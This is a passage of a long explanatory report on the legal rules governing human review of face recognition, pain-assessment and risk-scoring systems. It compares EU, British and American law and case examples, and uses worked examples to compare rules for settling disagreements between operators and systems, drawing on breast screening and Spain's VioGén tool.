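Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people through a database without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If only one of them confirms the match, the organisation may not act on it, however high the score. The rule doesn't apply when the system finds no match and an operator thinks it should have.

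The second check is most useful if the second reviewer doesn't know what the first decided, but the Article requires only that the checks be separate. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. Under Article 12, the system's log must identify both people, but it doesn't have to include their reasons.

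Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule only if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate for them. If governments use this exemption widely, the rule will mainly protect people from private users, such as a shop owner who searches security footage for a thief.

### Which checks fall outside the rule

The Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of systems that are excluded and systems that are not.

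| Use | Remote biometric identification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A gate compares a traveller with the photograph in her passport | No | It only verifies a claimed identity |
| The same gate also searches a criminal database for her face | Yes | It now does more than verify her claim |
| Police search a database with a photograph taken in custody | No | The suspect takes an active part |
| A stadium checks people at the entrance against a list of banned fans | No | They step in front of the camera to get in |
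| Police search a database for a burglar filmed by a private camera | Yes | He takes no part in the search |

The legal distinction therefore differs from the one between verification and identification. A custody photograph is usually sharp, but police may compare it with millions of faces, which makes a convincing lookalike more likely. Article 14(5) does not require a second check of the result, because the suspect was present and took part. The rule is mainly meant to address surveillance of people who may not know about it, and whether they know is a poor predictor of false matches.

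Suppliers can't avoid the high-risk rules just by calling a match a "lead". The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment, but under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system designed to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case doesn't qualify. A court could interpret the Act differently.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page has a further list of four high-risk uses for border authorities, one of which is identifying people for purposes other than verifying travel documents. A European version of Mobile Fortify would probably be on that list, so the officer would need the power to override it. She would need a second reviewer only if the app also counted as remote identification.

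### Police searches and the new dates

When police search recorded images, Article 26(10) prohibits any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. The European Commission suggests that an investigator could also check whether the person was somewhere else at the time, the kind of evidence that cleared Osorio in Kentucky. Police must document each search in the case file. To track a known suspect through footage, they also need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need it for a first attempt to identify the person in a video.

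The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim or a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, the police may not take an adverse legal decision based solely on an alert. This part of the Act has applied since February 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

Most of the other rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. The high-risk rules for biometrics and migration now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those for policing apply from the same date. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.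 Under the original Act, older parts of the EU's large databases, which include the Entry/Exit System, had until the end of 2030 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*.

### The officer who always accepts the match

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with safeguards.

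Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is the equivalent for police and prosecutors. It requires member states to prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Both articles set extra conditions for sensitive data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone.

A closed passport gate doesn't normally break these rules, because an officer makes the decision about the traveller. But an organisation could try to avoid the rules by having a person at the end of an automated process sign whatever it produces. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

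A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so the applicant doesn't have to invoke it.

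By the same reasoning, if an officer has accepted every match for a year, the match could count as the decision and her approval as a formality. A court would still have to extend the judgment from credit scores to face recognition and, if she works for the police, from the GDPR to the Directive. The two articles are worded similarly enough to make this plausible. If a national law authorises the automated decision and contains the necessary safeguards, the police force could rely on that law in its defence.

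The officer's record would also be weaker evidence than it looks. By the Metropolitan Police's own recent count, about one alert in 208 was false. At that rate, an officer who judged every alert correctly would accept 99.5% of them, and after 100 alerts she would have a 62% chance of having seen no false ones. A colleague who approved every alert without looking would have nearly the same record. To tell the two officers apart, a court would need to know what each had checked and whether she rejected false matches that her force had planted as a test. In the 2016–19 London trials, most alerts were probably false, so an officer who accepted every alert would have been much more suspicious.

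### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which treat a decision as solely automated unless a person played a "meaningful" part in it. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires an organisation assessing a person's part to consider how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

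For most decisions, the new law is looser than the GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to a right of challenge, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). An organisation may automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it and lets them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

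A stricter rule applies when police use face recognition to identify people, because this involves sensitive data. An adverse decision with a legal or similarly significant effect needs meaningful human involvement, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law requires or authorises an automated decision. If a law does, the police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

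The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code. Most of the commentary concerns hiring, but its basic test also suits policing. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it. A constable meets that test if she can let a passer-by go when she thinks the alert is false. If her sergeant reprimands everyone who rejects an alert, her authority is only formal. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

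The rules for the British intelligence services are weaker. Their decisions don't count as entirely automated if a human being has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An intelligence officer who approved every match without reading it would satisfy that test, because she could have rejected any of them, though a police officer who did the same would probably fail the test of meaningful involvement.

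### Corroboration in American states and cities

American rules are mostly local, and many require more evidence rather than human review. Washington State's 2020 law requires both. When a public agency uses face recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, trained people with the authority to change those decisions must review them. Police may use a match to establish probable cause only in combination with other evidence. Colorado passed a similar law in 2022, and Maryland's 2024 law requires police to have additional, independently obtained evidence.

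Virginia law bars police from using facial recognition matches in warrant applications, although a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence. This prevents a detective from presenting a similarity score to a judge as proof. But the judge may also see a witness's line-up choice without learning that software had picked out the suspect's face.

A 2019 Detroit police policy required a second examiner and a supervisor to approve a face recognition match before it reached the investigator. The policy was in force when officers arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023. The city's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams goes further. Police may not arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match and a line-up that followed from it. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they can hold such a line-up.

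The settlement also requires the police to train officers in the risks of face recognition and to audit cases since 2017 in which they used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years, so the rule has more force than an ordinary department policy such as the one Kilmer allegedly ignored in Florence, Kentucky.

### What approval of a pain device settles

No rule requires two people to confirm a pain score. The European Commission treats pain as a physical state rather than an emotion, so a pain app isn't an "emotion recognition" system under the AI Act. It can still be high-risk as a medical device if an outside body must assess it before sale, which EU device law generally requires for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

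Regulators approve a medical device for an intended use, which the manufacturer states on the label and in the instructions. The intended use covers which patients the device is for, who operates it and what the output is for. Under PainChek's American label, for instance, the score is only an aid to clinical judgement.

But approval mainly binds the manufacturer. The FDA doesn't supervise nurses, and federal law preserves practitioners' authority to use a legally sold device as they judge best for a patient. An American nursing home that refused extra painkillers to anyone who scored below seven would contradict the device's label, but the approval probably wouldn't stop it. A resident's family would have to rely on care standards or a negligence claim.

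EU law will be stronger from August 2028, when Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to use high-risk systems according to their instructions. A European home with the same policy could already be breaking Article 22 of the GDPR if the score alone decided who got pain relief. Carers fill in most of PainChek's checklist, but that is a weak argument that they were involved in the decision, because the checklist only supplies data for the score and gives them no say in what follows from it.

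### Robert Dillon's match under each set of rules

Dillon's arrest in Florida is a hard case for any rule about human review because, by his lawyers' account, everyone who reviewed the match accepted it. A sergeant ran the search, the investigator said he was convinced, and the restaurant's manager picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up.

Under the AI Act's rules from December 2027, the sergeant and the investigator could have served as the two reviewers if both had the necessary training. The two-person rule would then not have helped Dillon, even in a country that applied it to police. The line-up would also have let the force argue that it had not relied solely on the software. The search for other evidence was the point where the EU rules were most likely to stop the arrest. The investigator already had evidence that pointed away from Dillon, but the Act doesn't specify how much is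 needed to outweigh a match.

British data protection law would probably not have stopped the arrest. The investigator could reject the match, spoke to Dillon and arranged a line-up, and human involvement can be meaningful even when the person judges badly. In England and Wales, the code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 would have helped more, because it requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. An investigator who followed it would have looked into the manager's statement that the suspect was a regular customer.

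In Washington State, the line-up might have counted as the evidence police need besides the match. In Maryland, Dillon's lawyer could have argued that the line-up was not independent evidence, because the software had chosen the face that the manager picked. Detroit's settlement would have stopped the case before the line-up, since police had nothing else linking Dillon to the crime. The settlement offers the clearest protection of the five, and it would have worked even though nobody doubted the match.

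### After the operator decides

If the investigator had doubted the match and the sergeant had insisted on it, Article 14(5) would have barred the police from acting on it, unless they were exempt. The British and Washington rules require a reviewer with authority, but they don't settle what happens if a senior colleague disagrees with the reviewer. They also don't require the reviewer to record why he rejected the match, or the force to tell the next officer whose search returns the same man that the match was rejected.

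The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about airline passenger records. Governments search these records automatically for possible terrorists and serious criminals, and a person must review each hit. The court required clear, objective criteria for that review and records of how staff carried it out. It also required authorities to prefer the result of the human review to the automated result where appropriate. The judgment doesn't cover face recognition, but it shows that a law can give definite effect to a reviewer's decision to overrule a system.

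The laws require even less when the operator accepts the output. An inspector can check that a reject button exists, that staff have attended training and that the log contains two names. A police force could pass these checks whether its officers catch one false match in ten or nine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts such checklists with much more expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. For face recognition, an experiment would measure how many of the system's errors reviewers correct and how many of its right answers they overturn. Neither the AI Act nor the British Act sets a minimum standard for either figure, which is one reason critics fear that human review can make a poor system look acceptable.

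## Choosing whose judgement prevails

Most laws on human review leave open what an institution should do when the operator and the system disagree. The simplest rules are that the system always prevails or that the operator always does. An institution can also require both to agree before it takes an adverse action, let either one trigger a protective step, or send disputes to a third assessor.

### Five rules for the same 1,000 people

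Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have some condition, such as being in pain. The system detects 90% of them and correctly clears 90% of the other 900. The operator detects 80% and correctly clears 85%. Assume their errors are independent. A third judge, who is as accurate as the operator, sees only the cases on which they disagree.

| Rule | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
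| System prevails | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Operator prevails | 80 | 20 | 135 |
| Both must say yes | 72 | 28 | 14 |
| Either "yes" is enough | 98 | 2 | 212 |
| Third judge settles disputes | 93 | 7 | 43 |

If both must say yes, the institution finds 72 of the 90 cases that the system detects, because the operator confirms 80% of them. It also acts on about 14 of the system's 90 false alarms, because the operator repeats 15% of them. If either "yes" is enough, the institution misses only the two cases that both miss, but it acts on every false alarm from either one.

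The system and the operator disagree about 26 of the 100 people with the condition and 198 of the 900 without it, so the third judge must settle 224 disputes. The judge correctly flags 80% of the 26, which adds about 21 cases to the 72 that the system and the operator both flagged. The judge also wrongly flags 15% of the 198, which adds about 30 false alarms to the 14 on which they agreed.

Requiring both the system and the operator to say yes produces the fewest total errors, about 42, compared with 50 for the third judge and 100 for the system alone. But it misses four times as many cases as the third judge. Using the third judge produces fewer errors than the system alone in both columns, but requires a second look at nearly a quarter of the people.

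If the system and the operator must both say "no" before a request is refused, a "yes" from either is enough to approve it. When a ward requires the app and the nurse to agree before it withholds pain relief, either of them can trigger treatment. A passport gate is similar, because the software can admit a traveller and the officer can admit anyone the software rejects. Few genuine travellers are refused entry, but an impostor needs to get past only one of the two checks.

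### When both make the same mistakes

The table assumes that the operator and the system make errors independently, which is rare when both judge the same face. Suppose the operator is as accurate as before, but now makes half or all of the system's mistakes as well as some of her own.

| Rule | Independent errors | Operator repeats half of the system's errors | Operator repeats all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
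| Both must say yes | 72 found, 14 false alarms | 75 found, 45 false alarms | 80 found, 90 false alarms |
| Either "yes" is enough | 98 found, 212 false alarms | 95 found, 180 false alarms | 90 found, 135 false alarms |
| Third judge settles disputes | 93 found, 43 false alarms | 91 found, 65 false alarms | 88 found, 97 false alarms |
| Disputes to settle | 224 | 155 | 55 |

The system alone still finds 90 cases and raises 90 false alarms. When the operator repeats half of the system's errors, requiring a yes from both cuts false alarms by half, down from the earlier 85% reduction. When she repeats all of them, no rule that involves her does better than the system alone. Disputes also fall from 224 to 55, which a manager could mistake for improvement by the operators.

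Showing operators the system's answer can lead them to repeat its errors. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, 14 of which contained a cancer that the AI had missed. On those 14, radiologists working without the AI had a detection rate 32% higher than those who used it.

### Deferring to the more reliable judge

The argument for letting the system prevail when it disagrees with the operator is that an institution should act on the most accurate judgement it has, and the system is more accurate than the operator.

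The philosophers Bjerring and Busch (2021) made a version of this argument about medicine. In their view, a doctor who takes her duty to the evidence seriously will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system, though they worry that this conflicts with patient-centred care. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, considered a harder case, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a patch of skin differently with about equal confidence. They thought the dermatologist could reasonably defer to the algorithm, since developers probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts. But they pointed out that she can't tell how much weight to give the algorithm's answer if she can't see how the algorithm reached it.

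A system or person that is more accurate overall can still be wrong in most disagreements of one kind, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises. In the worked example with independent errors, the system's result is positive and the operator's is negative for 94 or 95 people. Only 18 of them have the condition, so the less accurate operator is right about four times in five. When the system's result is negative and the operator's is positive, the system is right 94% of the time. The negative result is usually right in both kinds of disagreement because only one person in ten has the condition.

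The argument also depends on both sides judging the same evidence. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners because that worked best for similar patients. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding after earlier bad experiences with the drugs. The system's record with similar patients gives the doctor reason to reconsider, but she can't learn from it how much weight to give this patient's fears.

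In that example, the doctor could also choose a short course of the drug, which neither she nor the system had proposed at first. Pozzi and colleagues use this to argue that a disagreement can improve a decision without either judgement prevailing. Compromise is harder when the question is whether two photographs show the same man, but a constable can still ask him for identification before deciding whether to arrest him.

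The case for deferring to the system is strongest when it and the operator have only the same two images, it has performed well on similar ones, and the institution has measured how often its operators are right when they disagree with the system. For face recognition, Phillips and colleagues similarly recommend using the machine's rating alone when the person is much less accurate. The operator has a much better reason to overrule the system when she has seen a scar or a passport that the system could not take into account.

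### A person who can answer for the decision

Many people object to operators deferring to a recognition system because somebody has to answer for an arrest or a missed diagnosis. Answering for a decision means giving reasons for it and accepting blame or liability if it was careless. A program can do neither, so a person should have the final say.

In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of the students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested, accurate algorithm, while 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should.

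A human decision can still be the worse one. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of the Smiler, a roller coaster at Alton Towers in Britain, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after a person overruled the computerised safety system. Somebody has to answer for a decision, which is a reason to give a person the final say, but this doesn't make her judgement stronger evidence.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a doctor can't resolve a disagreement with a program the way she can with a colleague, by exchanging reasons until one of them changes their mind or they agree to get more tests. If she follows the program, she may be unable to explain the diagnosis, and if she rejects it, she has to justify overruling a system that is usually right. They compare the program to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a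 different diagnosis and then dies before explaining it. In their view, the doctor may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

One proposed solution is the "rule of disagreement". A doctor can proceed if the system confirms her diagnosis, but must get a second opinion from another doctor if it contradicts her. This saves the second doctor's time in most cases, and in the rest, two doctors can take responsibility for the final diagnosis.

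The rule has drawbacks. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a clot in the lung may need treatment before a second doctor is free, and that the second doctor may recommend a third option. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, also object that a diagnosis needs just as much justification when the doctor and the system agree. The table of shared errors supports this objection, since mistakes that both make never reach the second doctor.

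Doctors could also evade the rule by looking at the system's answer first and fitting their own diagnosis to it, as Kempt and Nagel acknowledge in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021). They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

An operator with the final say may still have little control over what goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but years of flying with automation had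 given them little practice at taking over when it disconnected.

Elish's argument also applies to Richard Jager, the officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno. Jager was still responsible for the arrest, but blaming him alone would not have ended the custom he described of accepting matches from businesses.

In a 2022 review of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, the policy scholar Ben Green found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies also let an agency defend a poor system by pointing out that a person checks it. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

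Giving a human operator the final say achieves little unless she has the time, information and authority to use it, and the institution has tested whether she catches errors, but this doesn't support letting a poor system decide alone.

### Reasons that the subject can contest

A third argument is that people who are refused entry or arrested should be able to contest the decision, which requires knowing the reasons for it. A similarity score of 0.93 gives them nothing to dispute, so an institution should not act against them unless an operator can give independent reasons.

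One objection is that people can't always give good reasons either. If an officer says "it just looks like him", the man learns no more than he did from the score. He can check a more specific reason, such as a scar, but the officer may have thought of it only after making up her mind.

Developers have tried to make programs give reasons for their outputs. One method, LIME, lists the features of a case that most affected the output. Kempt and Nagel reply that such a list describes statistical associations, which the doctor has to interpret using her own assumptions, so she may see her own reasoning in it. Pozzi and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can also give people confidence in a wrong answer.

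Reasons may matter less than the argument assumes, because a person can refute a decision without knowing how it was reached. A man whose till log shows he was working in another state at the time can show that a face match is wrong, even if nobody can explain the match score. To do so, he needs to know that police used a match, what it was supposed to show, and who can reconsider it. To challenge the match itself, he also needs the two images, the other candidates the system returned, and its error rates.

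A right to contest a decision is also different from having to make it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients can't reasonably arbitrate between a doctor and a system when they aren't equipped to assess either. Still, 30.5% of the German students agreed that the patient should choose whose judgement to follow. A patient can choose between treatments according to what she fears or values, and being told that the doctor and the system disagree may help her do so, but she can't be expected to work out which of them has read the scan correctly.

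The argument supports requiring a system and an operator to agree before an adverse action, provided the operator has a reason that the person affected could check. Withholding protection can also be an adverse action, as the Spanish police's experience shows.

### VioGén, where officers could only raise the risk

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to predict the risk that women who report violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Unlike a face recognition system, it relies on an officer's answers to a set of questions about the case, which a formula converts into one of several risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early days, called it a "simple algorithm" but declined to give the exact formula, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts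 to forecast gender violence*.

The risk level guides how much protection police provide. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that nine or ten women a month are rated at extreme risk, which brings 24-hour police protection.

Officers could raise the system's risk rating if they thought the woman was in more danger, but they could not lower it. This rule lets either the system or an officer trigger protection, so a woman can still be protected if the officer doesn't believe her or thinks she is exaggerating. But nobody on the case can correct a rating that is too high, and officers guarding one woman are not available to guard another.

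In practice, officers rarely changed the level VioGén assigned. A 2014 study found that they kept it in 95% of cases. Campaigners and journalists still repeat this figure, although police have since revised the questionnaire. An audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, described the human oversight as "minimal and inconsistent" in a text reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

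The 95% figure doesn't prove that officers deferred to the formula. They had answered its questions themselves, so the result already reflected their view of the case, and they may have agreed with most of the levels. But they also had reasons not to raise a level. A higher level requires more police time, and an officer who leaves it unchanged can say that she followed the system.

Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police in Madrid in 2022. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, and the VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband was released after a night in custody, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death. The officer could have raised the risk level, but the procedure did not require anyone to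 review it.

Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes figures showing that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated low reported further harm. At the 14% rate, 140 of every 1,000 women rated low would report further harm. If officers raised the risk level for 5% of those 1,000 women, they could reach at most 50 of the 140.

The deaths are harder to interpret. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* counts 71 women murdered between 2003 and 2021 who had filed a report but had not received a risk level that brought police protection. The count begins four years before VioGén did, so not all of the deaths can be due to the system. Eticas also reports that 45% of cases received the lowest rating. In a group that large, some women would be killed even if each woman's risk really was small.

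Acting on a correct prediction can also make it look wrong. If VioGén rates a woman's risk as high and police protection then prevents an attack, the records will look the same as if she had never been in danger. A match at a passport gate doesn't have this problem, because the officer's response doesn't change who the traveller is.

Critics and defenders of VioGén also lack an obvious benchmark. The Star reports that the tool has reduced repeat attacks overall. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that published research is fairly positive, but that much of it comes from researchers who work on the tool with the Spanish government. The alternatives may be no better. The criminologist Juan José Medina Ariza and colleagues found in 2019 that DASH, a checklist British police use, was "at best, weakly predictive" of further victimisation.

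VioGén let officers raise a risk level but not lower it, which was sensible because a missed case can be fatal. But it relied on one busy officer to challenge a rating that was too low. A force could also have a second officer read a sample of low-rated cases without seeing their ratings. It could allow reductions when two officers agree and record why, so that a mistaken high rating doesn't use protection that someone else needs.

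### Third readers in breast screening

Breast screening has used a third judge to settle such disputes the longest. In Britain, two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, one or more other readers settle the case, a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want to recall the woman.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when AI replaces the second reader. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and knew which women developed cancer over roughly the next three years. Pairs of readers from a group of 22 arbitrated 8,732 cases, some from the usual human readings and some from one reading by a human and one by Google's AI. Several of the researchers work for Google.

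After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well. The human readers found 48.0% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.5% of the other women. With AI, the figures were 49.2% and 96.8%. The detection rates look low because the count includes cancers found only when a woman developed symptoms or came to her next screening.

Those later cancers show the limits of a human arbitrator, because the arbitrators rejected most of the early warnings that the AI had added. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of these cancers, compared with about 14% for two human readers. After arbitration, 8–9% were still flagged with AI and about 6% without it.

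In the worked example, the third judge found 80% of the disputed cases because her errors were independent of everyone else's. Here, the disputed cancers were mostly ones that human readers had already missed, and the arbitrators were also human readers. A human third judge will tend to side with the operator in the cases where the system detects something that people don't.

The arbitrators still had good reasons for many of their decisions. They overruled the AI's recall for 2,307 women without cancer and 93 with it, so following the AI every time would have meant about 25 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found. The cancer's position was known in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators could also compare many of the mammograms with earlier ones from the same women, which the AI did not analyse.

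A Swedish trial suggests that panels treat mammograms flagged by AI differently from those flagged by radiologists. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, followed 54,991 women. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and a panel held a consensus discussion of every case that at least one of them flagged.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Share recalled | Share of those recalled who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
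|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25.0% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 283 |

The radiologists probably gave their colleagues' flags too much weight when the AI had flagged nothing. They recalled three times as many women after a flag from a single colleague as after a flag from the AI alone, but found half as many cancers. This may be partly because they were good at picking out the few AI flags that mattered. But they also recalled 360 women because two radiologists agreed, and found cancer in only nine of them.

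The table also shows that a second opinion can be much more informative when it comes from a different kind of judge. When one radiologist had flagged a mammogram, cancer was found about seven times as often if the AI also flagged it as if the second radiologist did. This may be because the AI was more accurate or because its errors overlapped less with the first radiologist's.

AI can increase the time spent on arbitration. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. The researchers still estimated that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44%, because the AI replaced many first-stage readings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* similarly estimates 60% more arbitration readings but a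 third less reading time overall.

Hospitals can also keep both human readers and use AI only to flag extra cases. ReachMD's *AI as a Third Reader in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports that this raised the detection rate in a German study from 0.68% to 0.75%, or seven more cancers per 10,000 women. It also led to more case discussions and recalls. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, 1,345 cases had another human review because of extra AI flags, which led to 55 recalls and found 11 cancers. A stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases to review and found ten of the 11 cancers. The other 449 reviews found one more cancer and may well be worth doing, since most of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading.

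A hospital can get more from arbitration by hiding which opinion came from the AI, so that the arbitrator judges the marked area on its merits. For the cases the AI flags most strongly, the hospital could offer an extra scan instead of asking another person to look at the same image.

### Matching the rule to the harm

In the worked example, the best rule depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Among people flagged only by the system, there are about four false alarms for each real case, so acting on these flags makes sense only if a missed case is more than about four times as harmful as a false alarm. Among people flagged only by the operator, there are about 15 false alarms for each real case, so a missed case must be more than about 15 times as harmful. The same method gives the thresholds for a third judge, if settling a dispute has no downsides of its own.

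| Rule | When it is best without a third judge | When it is best with one |
|---|---|---|
| Both must say yes | A missed case is less than 4 times as harmful as a false alarm | Less than 1.4 times |
| System prevails | 4 to 15 times | Never |
| Third judge settles disputes | Not available | 1.4 to 32 times |
| Either "yes" is enough | More than 15 times | More than 32 times |
| Operator prevails | Never | Never |

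The operator never prevails in this table because she is less accurate than the system on both measures and has no extra evidence. She should prevail when she has such evidence, or when the system is working in conditions where it hasn't been tested, such as a pain app assessing a paralysed face.

Settling disputes takes resources. If a missed case is five times as harmful as a false alarm, using the third judge's verdict instead of the system's in all 224 disputes prevents as much harm as 61 false alarms would cause. This is worthwhile only if the burden of settling each dispute is less than about a quarter of the harm of a false alarm.

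The limits also depend on the base rate. If one person in 100 had the condition instead of one in ten, the limits of 4 and 15 would rise to about 47 and 167. Shared errors widen the range in which the system alone does best, because they make the operator's agreement or dissent less informative.

An arrest should require the system and the operator to agree, because a wrongful arrest does serious harm and most people who walk past a camera are not wanted. Robert Dillon's case shows that agreement about a face is not enough, so the police should also need evidence that doesn't depend on appearance. On a dementia ward, either the app or the nurse should be able to trigger an examination, since an unnecessary one takes a few minutes and a missed fracture can mean weeks of pain. A third judge suits breast screening because the images can wait a day or two and missed cancers and false alarms both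 matter.

It is reasonable to let the system prevail when there are many cases, mistakes are easy to reverse and the operator has no information that the system lacks. For example, a passport gate can open for a strong match, although an impostor who gets through may be hard to find again. But the decision to refuse a traveller entry should rest with an officer who has examined her documents.

An institution needs to choose a rule for each action, since a single dispute can involve several actions. An alert can be enough for a constable to ask a man his name, but an arrest requires her own agreement and further evidence. On a ward, a nurse's suspicion that a patient is in pain is enough to call a doctor, but the doctor must decide whether to give an opioid, whatever the pain-assessment app shows.

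## Handling a dispute step by step

An institution needs a procedure for what an operator should do in the minutes after she disagrees with the system, as well as a rule about whose judgement prevails. Police and forensic bodies have published parts of such a procedure. For example, the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) has drafted guidance on using face search results as leads. Its members are more than 50 police and intelligence organisations and businesses, including some that develop the software, according to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*.

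Some of this guidance is provisional. The FISWG draft was open for comment until May 2026. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* (2026) is a proposed American standard from a fingerprint subcommittee and may still change. Edakoth and colleagues point out that FISWG's existing guidelines for reviewers focus on procedure rather than on how accurate the reviewer and the software are together.

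A full procedure has nine steps. Some have relevant experimental evidence, while others are based on forensic custom or on reasoning about errors and harm.

| Step | Choice to make | Sign of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the operator's own judgement | Yes, no or unsure, how sure, and why | Operators fill it in after seeing the output | Experiments: no clear gain in accuracy, but it preserves an independent view |
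| Show the output with its error rate | Which rate fits this case | Staff quote the manufacturer's figure | Experiments: stating the accuracy has not improved judgements |
| Name the type of dispute | Poor input, same evidence, extra evidence or wrong record | Most disputes end up under "other" | Forensic custom |
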